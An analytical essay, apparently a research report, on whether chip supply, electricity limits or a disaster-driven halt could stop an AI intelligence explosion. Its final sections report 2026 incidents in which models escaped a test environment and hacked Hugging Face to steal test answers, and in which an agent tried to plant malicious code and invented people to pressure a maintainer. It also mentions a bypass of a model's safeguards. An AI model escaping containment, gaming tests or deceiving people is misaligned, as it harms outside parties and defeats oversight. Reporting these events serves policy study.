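The results differ because operations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls tenfold, and the leading models need a thousand times more compute, an experiment at that scale costs a hundred times as much. In both analyses, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing labor if it is getting cheaper, but that companies can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

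Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. But with equal weights, even an elasticity of 0.89 would let research effort grow about 300-fold before it reached the cap.

The estimate near zero rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute at only one company in one year, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Both estimates also describe human researchers, whereas AI researchers might be better at learning from small experiments, or might propose so many ideas that testing becomes a greater burden.

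### Can better algorithms stretch the same chips?

Even if researchers can't do without compute, they may learn to do more with what they have. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after five years a fixed stock of chips could do work that would have taken almost 7,800 times as many chips at the start. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, including threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. At threefold a year, the five-year gain would be 243-fold.

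Recent evidence from Anthropic also suggests that algorithms matter more than the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

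Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This makes sense if most of a company's research compute goes to finding better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. So small training runs are poor evidence that a company could manage with few chips.

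Whether better algorithms remove the bottleneck depends on how large the experiments have to be. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers and three times as many experiments with models as capable as last year's. If those experiments are good enough, labor and effective compute grow together, and the cap rises with them at any elasticity. But the efficiency gain also makes the leading models more capable. If experiments have to keep up with those models to be useful, a company can run only as many as before.

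AI could still get around this limit by becoming better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If it could learn as much from a model a thousandth the size, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one takes now. Each such improvement would raise the limit only once, so AI would have to keep improving its predictions to keep raising it.

### Did past progress depend on growing compute?

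All the estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when companies were also adding chips. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so nobody has directly observed how fast algorithms improve when compute is fixed.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to a 98-fold gain for the largest models and less than eightfold for small ones. Some of the best methods evidently need a lot of compute to be effective, so measured algorithmic progress would probably have been much slower if compute had stayed fixed.

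Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose compute is 10 and algorithm quality is 5, so capability is 50. Doubling algorithm quality doubles capability to 100. Further improvements in algorithms then add nothing until compute grows.

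But researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have more chips. Companies short of compute would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Progress might slow at first and then recover as researchers changed direction. The historical figures for small models are therefore too pessimistic as a forecast, and those for large models are probably too optimistic.

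The sharp acceleration in 2026 leaves the same question open. Researchers at METR analyzed OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Standard formulas relating compute to loss would have suggested a slowdown.

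Better algorithms, more compute or both could explain such a change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have solved its technical problems, applied two years of human research at once and used compute already available for a larger training run. If so, the acceleration depended partly on extra chips and is weak evidence about what would happen without them. The commenter offers this only as a default explanation that others should have to rule out.

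### Could AI progress accelerate on fixed compute?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labor. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The actual figure since early 2025 has been about 9 percent.

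The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points by then, and 16 increases of 9 percent compound to about a fourfold increase. To meet the 15 percent threshold, AI would have had to make the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think each point is becoming more valuable. They conclude that AI research was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but they don't rule one out in the near future.

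Later evidence suggests that the threshold is closer. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic as moderate evidence that an explosion is more likely, and as stronger evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon. Full automation might not lead to an explosion, because fixed compute could still keep progress from accelerating.

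Some direct evidence also suggests that extra AI labor can run out of useful work. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. The budget covered both the agents and their experiments, so the problem may have been a lack of good ideas, which better agents could supply, rather than a shortage of chips.

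### Preventing, slowing or ending an explosion

A shortage *prevents* an explosion if AI can do all the research but there is never enough compute for progress to accelerate. It *slows* an explosion if progress continues but has to wait for more chips. If AI systems have already made large gains, a shortage can *end* the explosion at a level far above human intelligence.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) shows how the size of the initial compute supply affects the delay. In one of his scenarios, software progress alone would take AI from human level to superintelligence in about 12 years, but superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute, and the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. These numbers are illustrative, and the results in the table follow from his formulas.

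| Compute available when software could first support human-level AI | Effect of the shortage |
|---|---|
| 8 times what is needed | None |
| Twice what is needed | Superintelligence comes about 4 years late |
| Three-quarters of what is needed | Human-level AI comes about a year late and superintelligence nearly 8 |

Even the longest of these delays would fit within the decades that Chalmers allows for each step. Burtsev's 28 percent is also much slower than the recent growth of AI compute, about 3.3-fold a year. At the recent pace, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years.

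A proposal from the AI Futures Project gives another rough idea of how much a smaller supply of compute would matter. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies move compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that capping the share for capabilities at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An example company in their proposal starts with 64 percent, so even a cut of about three-quarters would cause only a limited delay.

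*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that an explosion can accelerate at first and then level off at some limit, which may be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than some other kind of computer, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data could also run out in fields where answers are hard to check, in which case AI might become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at other work.

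Different explosions could therefore stop at different levels. A shortage of compute affects Chalmers's conclusion only if it stops the explosion before AI++, and then only until somebody finds more compute or a better way to use it. Ord also mentions a limit that would be very hard to escape, since the solar system has only one star and reaching others would take a long time. But a civilization that had used most of the sun's energy for computing would probably have passed AI++ long before.

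Ord thinks an explosion is likely to meet a limit on speed before it reaches a ceiling on intelligence. Each generation of AI takes time to design, train and test, and that time probably can't shrink to zero. If each of the 49 generations in Chalmers's example takes a month or more, the hundredfold increase takes at least four years. If each had to wait three years for a new chip factory, it would take 147 years, far longer than the decades Chalmers allows between AI+ and AI++.

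### Could AI make more chips?

AI systems could relieve a shortage by improving chips. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version in 1985. In his scenario, computing speed doubles every two years at first, but once AI does the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

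Real chips would not follow this schedule. Ord points out that each doubling has needed more labor and money than the last, and that factories take time to produce even a well-designed chip. AI could design better chips for existing factories and write software that uses chips more efficiently relatively quickly, but a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. New factories also depend on mines, equipment and electricity. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a delay in any one of them could hold up the rest.

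AI companies could get more chips sooner by outbidding other buyers. Buying all of the world's advanced logic production would give them roughly eight times as much as they used in 2025. But they already used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which would limit the gain until manufacturers expanded capacity for both.

Money from AI can pay for that expansion. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which help produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within AI companies, though investors still supply most of the money. They expect the wider economic loop, in which AI speeds up growth and growth pays for compute, to work more slowly than improvements in software. It could also fail if economic growth couldn't keep up with the cost of the next generation of AI.

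As long as factories keep adding chips, a shortage is more likely to slow an explosion to the pace of construction than to prevent it. A shortage would meet the persistence requirement only if the supply of chips stopped growing, or grew too slowly to matter, for as long as people or AI systems kept trying to expand it. Better algorithms would also have to fall short of producing AI++ on existing chips.

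## Can electricity supply slow an accelerating research cascade?

More chips help only if there is electricity to run them. Chalmers expected energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and thought AI+ systems would probably find further ways to exploit them.

A rough calculation supports him. The largest AI data center had a capacity of about 1.04 gigawatts (GW) in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average. American power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Even if every generation of AI needed twice as much power as the last, a project that began with 1 GW would need most of that capacity only after ten doublings.

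At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, ten doublings would take more than eight years. A research cascade, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, might move much faster than that. Electricity could therefore slow the cascade even if the total supply is large enough.

### How much power does AI need?

Training GPT-4 in early 2023 took about 22 MW. By August 2025 the largest training runs took 100 to 150 MW each, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI. The report projects 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Power needs rise because the compute used in training has grown about 4.2-fold a year, while EPRI expects chips and data centers to become only 33 to 52 percent more efficient each year. Companies can spread a training run over more days to lower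 the power it needs at any moment, but the longest runs already last over 100 days.

The power that computers in the largest AI data center can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The largest site that Epoch AI expects from current construction is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2,260 MW in spring 2028. If nobody finishes a larger one by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 16 months. A company could still do so, because a gigawatt data center can be built in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025).

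Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers of all kinds used 4.7 percent of American electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. They start from expected shipments of computers and do not model limits on the grid, so their figures describe how much electricity the equipment would use if utilities could supply it.

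Forecasts for later years are much less stable. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need 194 GW by 2035, up from the 106 GW it had forecast seven months earlier.

### Why the grid grows more slowly

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) describes an insurance broker's analysis which found that, since 2000, power to American data centers has grown by an average of 19 percent a year and grid capacity by 2 percent. Comparing these rates makes the problem look worse than it has been so far, because data centers took only about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19 percent would therefore add about 1 percent of the grid's capacity in a year, roughly half of what the grid gains. But if both rates continued, data centers would absorb all the grid's growth by about 2030, leaving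 nothing for electric cars, heating and new factories.

The grid's first difficulty is generating enough power. American generating capacity rose by 172 GW between 2010 and about 2025, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity toward meeting peak demand but only 13 percent of a solar farm's. By that measure, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS concludes that the capacity available at peak times has not grown since 2010.

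Gas plants can run at almost any time, but their turbines are scarce. Builders can finish a gas plant in as little as a year once they have the equipment, yet CSIS estimated in 2025 that a project ordering turbines then would probably not produce power until 2030 or later.

Data centers also need transmission lines, and an average overhead line takes more than ten years to plan, finance and build, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Utilities have reason to be careful about such long projects. In the 1970s, a public power company in Washington State began building five nuclear plants to meet a predicted shortage. Demand grew much less than expected, the company finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds.

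Before a power plant or a data center can join the grid, the grid operator simulates peak demand to work out which lines and substations need upgrading. The applicant then decides whether to pay for the upgrades. If one applicant withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it in the queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, new ones can wait up to seven years for power.

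Many requests in grid connection queues are speculative. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers in Texas totaled 143.5 GW, far more than the state grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. After the utility AEP Ohio tightened its rules for applicants, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Queue size is therefore a poor guide to future demand, but speculative requests can still delay serious ones.

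An approved project still needs transformers, which adjust the voltage between the grid and the data center. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for them at four or five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers. New power plants and transmission lines also need permits, and local voters may reject a data center.

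These delays partly overlap, since a developer can order transformers while waiting for the grid operator's study. But one missing component can leave a finished building without power. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 already faces delays or cancellation.

### Is there a shortage of electricity?

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. CSIS says there is effectively no spare capacity nationally. These claims are compatible because the first is mainly about energy over a whole year and the second about capacity at the busiest hours. Grid operators build for a few very hot or cold days, so much of the capacity is idle at other times. In Texas, 42 percent of generating capacity sat unused for half of 2024.

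How long a power shortage would last depends partly on whether fuel or equipment is scarce. If a country were short of fuel, every new data center would make the shortage worse. But a data center waiting for a transformer can run normally once the transformer arrives.

In the meantime, utilities are unlikely to connect customers they cannot reliably serve, the grid consultant Rob Gramlich said in an interview for *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He expects data centers to wait years for full service or accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. AI companies would therefore get computing power later than they wanted, but their existing data centers would keep running.

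### Gas plants beside data centers

A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own power. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. It brought 140 MW of computing online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The turbines sharply raised levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, in nearby neighborhoods. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a finding that a third of planned American data centers would generate power on site, mostly from gas.

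Electricity from small generators costs more than electricity from a large power plant, but AI companies can afford it. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW, which works out to at least $33 billion per gigawatt, or about $6.7 billion a year over five years. Running 1 GW all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $1.4 billion even at the average household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would raise the combined yearly cost of the data center and its electricity from about $8.1 billion to $9.5 billion, or 17 percent.

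Waiting for power can cost a company more than paying extra for it. If the company has already bought its chips, a year without power wastes about $6.7 billion of equipment, while paying double for electricity for the whole five years would cost about $7 billion.

xAI opened its Memphis site in 122 days, but that speed may be hard to match at larger scale, because a gigawatt site would need seven times as much equipment and many companies want turbines at once. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* predicts that gas turbines and engines will dominate new supply for two to five years, and that new nuclear plants and long transmission lines will be feasible in five to ten. The nuclear estimate looks optimistic, since the most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades.

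### Using less power at peak times

Data centers could also promise to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the existing grid could support another 76 GW of demand if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, with all the cuts made at peak times. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University estimate that roughly 100 GW could be added without new power plants or lines. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to need about 17 GW of new connections a year until 2030, so 76 GW would cover more than four years of growth.

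A cut of 0.25 percent is equivalent to switching everything off for about 22 hours a year. That would barely delay a training run, but a company serving customers might need batteries. At an illustrative price of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site would need $2.2 billion worth of batteries to cover all 22 hours in one stretch. If the hours were instead spread over eleven separate two-hour peaks, the batteries could recharge in between, and $200 million worth would be enough.

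Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Grid operators would have to trust that a site will cut its demand when asked, and many of their rules assume that every customer runs at full power during a peak.

### Several sites, or another country

The largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW, while a leading training run might need 10 GW by 2030 if trends continue. Companies could split such a run between sites. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

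AI research should be easier to spread across sites than a single training run. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher can work on separate experiments, and most would not need to exchange data constantly. Several medium-sized sites could therefore support a research cascade if together they had enough electricity.

Building abroad offers limited help because few countries have enough electricity. An extra 30 GW, roughly what AI data centers worldwide could draw at the end of 2025, would equal about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of the United Kingdom's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Each country could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites.

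China is the main exception. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured its AI centers in 2025 and said that people there considered power a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips. If China also solved its chip problem, an American power shortage could help it catch up, and an intelligence explosion might then begin there.

### Is power the main constraint?

CSIS considers electricity the tightest limit on American computing and says large companies cannot power all the chips they own. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have described power as a limit on AI. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* attributes the problem to a "structural timing gap" between companies that plan around product releases and utilities that plan around infrastructure and regulation.

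Ostrovsky is more optimistic and thinks American supply will "probably" keep up with demand, because anyone who can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power too. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton leaves open whether power, chips, money, politics or something else will matter most.

So far, the leading companies have found the power they need for ever larger sites. CSIS relied on data from early 2025, and by November 2026 a gigawatt data center was running. This is good evidence that the bottleneck has not stopped the leaders, but weaker evidence that it has not slowed them, since they might have built more with faster connections. Their success is also a poor guide to the prospects of smaller companies, which cannot outbid them for turbines and transformers.

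A company can run only as many chips as it both owns and can power. AI companies already use nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, so unlimited electricity would not let them expand their compute much faster until chipmakers also increased production faster. The main constraint can therefore shift between power and chips, depending on which has grown more slowly.

### What if AI's power supply stopped growing?

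Suppose that AI companies kept the power they had but could never get any more. Their compute would still grow, because

compute = power × efficiency,

where compute is in operations per second, power is in watts, and efficiency is in operations per joule. (A watt is one joule per second.) Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. The record data centers fit this estimate well. Their power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that their computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The difference implies an efficiency gain of about 43 percent a year.

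If compute per watt grows 40 percent a year, total compute doubles in a little over two years with no extra power. EPRI's range of 33 to 52 percent gives doubling times of 20 to 29 months. But companies would achieve these doubling times only if they replaced all their chips every year. If they keep each chip for five years, the lifetime that Smith and colleagues assume, and replace a fifth of their chips each year, compute grows more slowly at first. The table assumes that every chip is new when the freeze begins.

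| Years after the freeze | Compute if power had kept growing | Frozen power, all chips replaced yearly | Frozen power, a fifth replaced yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 11 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 390 times | 5.4 times | 3.1 times |

With the slower replacement, compute takes nearly four years to double. Better algorithms would add to the gains in every column, but researchers might find them more slowly if they had less compute for experiments.

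### A cascade measured in months

If a research cascade lasts only a year, better chips can add at most about 40 percent to its compute at fixed power. A gas plant, transmission line or large transformer ordered on the first day would probably not be ready in time, and only small generators could add much power. The cascade would therefore run mostly on electricity that companies had arranged before it began.

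AI companies already have enough electricity to train powerful models. The Memphis site drew up to 150 MW for about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1,500 watts per chip including cooling. At that rate, 1 GW could run about 670,000 H100s. At full speed, these chips could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, in under two days. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at a week per model, 1 GW would be enough for dozens of such training runs a year.

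Electricity supply would do more to limit how large the cascade grows than to prevent it from starting. Suppose each copy of an AI researcher, together with its experiments, uses 10 kilowatts, an illustrative figure. A 1 GW site could support 100,000 copies. A million would need 10 GW, more than any American power plant can produce. If better algorithms did the same work with a tenth of the compute, 1 GW could support a million copies. How much the extra copies would speed up research depends on how well their labor can substitute for compute.

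A company could also shift power from serving customers to research. According to EPRI, OpenAI and Google have reported devoting similar amounts of power to training models and to running them for users. A company with an even split could double the power available for research within days by turning its customers away. That would add as much compute as two years of efficiency gains, but it would cut off the company's revenue.

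AI systems might relieve part of the bottleneck. Connection agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months from request to agreement, and much of the work in that period consists of simulations and cost estimates that software could speed up. AI could also find sites with spare capacity or schedule computing around peaks in demand. It would do much less to shorten the time needed to manufacture a transformer or build a transmission line across several states, at least until it could run factories and construction crews.

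A longer explosion would give the grid time to catch up. Even if it never did, and AI++ needed a hundred times as much compute as companies now have, they could reach that level in about 14 years on today's power if chip efficiency improved by 40 percent a year and they replaced their chips every year. That is about ten years longer than at the recent pace of growth, but still within Chalmers's deadlines. A cap on power could therefore meet the persistence requirement only if efficiency gains from both chips and algorithms also ran out before AI++.

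## Would an AI disaster or public backlash lead to a halt?

Governments could also stop AI development on purpose, even if chips and electricity were plentiful. Many people who discuss a halt expect that only a disaster would bring one about. People who work on AI policy often use "warning shot" to mean a sub-catastrophic AI disaster, one that causes serious harm but leaves society and its institutions able to respond.

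*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes three obstacles to a worldwide ban on research into more powerful AI: people disagree about whether AI is dangerous, companies and governments want its benefits, and nobody wants to stop while rivals continue. The paper suggests that an accident could help with the first obstacle by convincing doubters, and with the third by giving rivals something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident.

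### From disaster to halt in five steps

For a disaster to stop an intelligence explosion in this way, five things have to happen.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The harm comes before the explosion | AI does no serious harm until it is too powerful to stop |
| People blame AI | Nobody can tell whether AI was involved, or people blame whoever used it |
| Leaders act | Lobbying, other crises or fear of rivals get in the way |
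| The response limits frontier development | Regulators fix or withdraw one product |
| Governments enforce the limits | They lack the legal powers, the inspectors or the will |

If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is 17 percent. It is 59 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and 3 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. Several disasters would provide several chances of a halt, but these would not be independent. If fear of China keeps Congress from acting after the first disaster, it may well prevent action after the second.

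Larger disasters are less likely to happen but more likely to cause a ban if they do. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident killing a hundred people has a 50 percent chance of happening and a 2 percent chance of causing a ban if it does. An accident killing a million has a 5 percent chance of happening and a 40 percent chance of causing a ban if it does. A ban caused by the larger accident is then twice as likely as one caused by the smaller, at 2 percent compared with 1 percent.

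A high death toll isn't enough by itself to bring about a halt. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet no country has given up cars. Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI accident would lead to a halt only if AI had clearly caused it and there were no easy way to prevent another by adjusting the system.

### Why some disasters change the law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a public problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some change policy. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on this work list things that attract attention to a disaster, including media coverage, deaths and damage, and how widely people feel the effects.

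Public attention to a disaster changes the law mainly when organized groups are ready to use it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast oil spills with the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A spill gives environmental groups powerful images and a stronger bargaining position, and policy often changes. Three Mile Island became a rallying cry because the United States already had a strong antinuclear movement, but according to the notes the accident had no real effect on policy.

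Even a disaster that leads to new laws may only make an industry safer, without halting it. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and the United States had a new oil pollution law by August 1990. The law required tankers to have double hulls, but companies went on shipping oil.

A prepared group can also steer the response to a disaster toward something it already wanted. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting frontier AI, gives the example of September 11. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Politicians who already want to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way, and so could officials who want more military AI.

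### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Cappelen and colleagues cite nuclear power as a possible precedent for a halt. They point out that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, even though it injured no one. But American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, so the accident can't have started the halt. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* points to slower growth in electricity demand, which also helped ruin the Washington State nuclear program.

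The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a clearer effect. Makarin, Qian and Wang find in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* that it slowed the worldwide growth in the number of nuclear plants, mainly through longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) describes how fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the disaster to lobby against new nuclear plants.

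According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the same research implies that the world built nearly 400 fewer plants than earlier trends predicted. That figure probably overstates Chernobyl's effect, since weaker demand would have slowed construction anyway.

Countries responded differently. Germany switched off its last three reactors in 2023, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who regrets the decision, calls it irreversible because demolition is too far along. Russia runs 34 reactors, including eight of the Chernobyl type, and is building more at home and abroad, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. Ukraine itself gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power, according to a Kennan Institute blog. China had no commercial reactors in 1986 and now has more than fifty.

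World nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly. It fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011, from 370 gigawatts to under 350, according to GZERO Media (2026). Three accidents in 32 years slowed nuclear power for decades and ended it in a few countries, but never stopped it worldwide. A similar response to an AI disaster would fall far short of the persistence requirement.

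A halt to AI might also be harder to achieve than abandoning nuclear power was, because a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute for it. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas instead, and the fossil fuel industry willingly helped them. Cappelen and colleagues' other example, the Hindenburg disaster that ended the age of passenger airships, is a weak comparison for the same reason, since airplanes were already replacing airships.

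### Pathogen research after COVID-19

COVID-19 was a far deadlier test, causing between 15 and 35 million extra deaths according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of which disasters might lead to action on AI. Researchers still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Some biosecurity experts had worried for years about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal. The field is small and, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, has brought little benefit, so banning the riskiest experiments should have meant giving up little.

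Yet by August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. The American government seemed inclined to stop funding it, but there was little or no international coordination, and the subject had become partisan. The pandemic killed millions without leading to a worldwide halt, even though several minor accidents in government laboratories had been enough for the United States to pause funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017.

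The uncertain origin of COVID-19 probably explains part of this, and an AI-assisted pandemic could be just as hard to trace. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. An attacker could also split the work across several accounts and models, so that no single company's records showed the whole plan. Doctors would also be using AI to develop vaccines, which would make a backlash against AI less likely.

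### The rogue agents of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. There was no doubt that AI was responsible. Some experts had said that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments act, and Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether this incident was such an event.

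A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its own tests had gone wrong. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

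AISI responded by tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. On September 7 the AI minister told Parliament about the summer's incidents, but also said that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced AI (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The government's October package included changes to legislation and new incident response (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents the package, which did not include a halt, as protection against AI risks. In November Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

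Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, and a bill requiring outside security audits. The White House said it was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte wanted more resources for the government's testing body (Whitford, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, 2026). Unusually, Representative Greg Casar had called for a law to slow AI down (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*).

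The closest thing to a halt came before either incident. In June, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. The American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. It had acted quickly and forcefully, but only against two products.

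These incidents killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to mass deaths, but they suggest that clear proof of AI's responsibility isn't enough to cause a halt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, thinks that one incident might not lead to regulation but that several together are alarming policymakers. Others wanted to change AI development without slowing it. Hugging Face's chief executive called for unrestricted open models, because commercial models had refused to help his company investigate the attack.

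### The November outages

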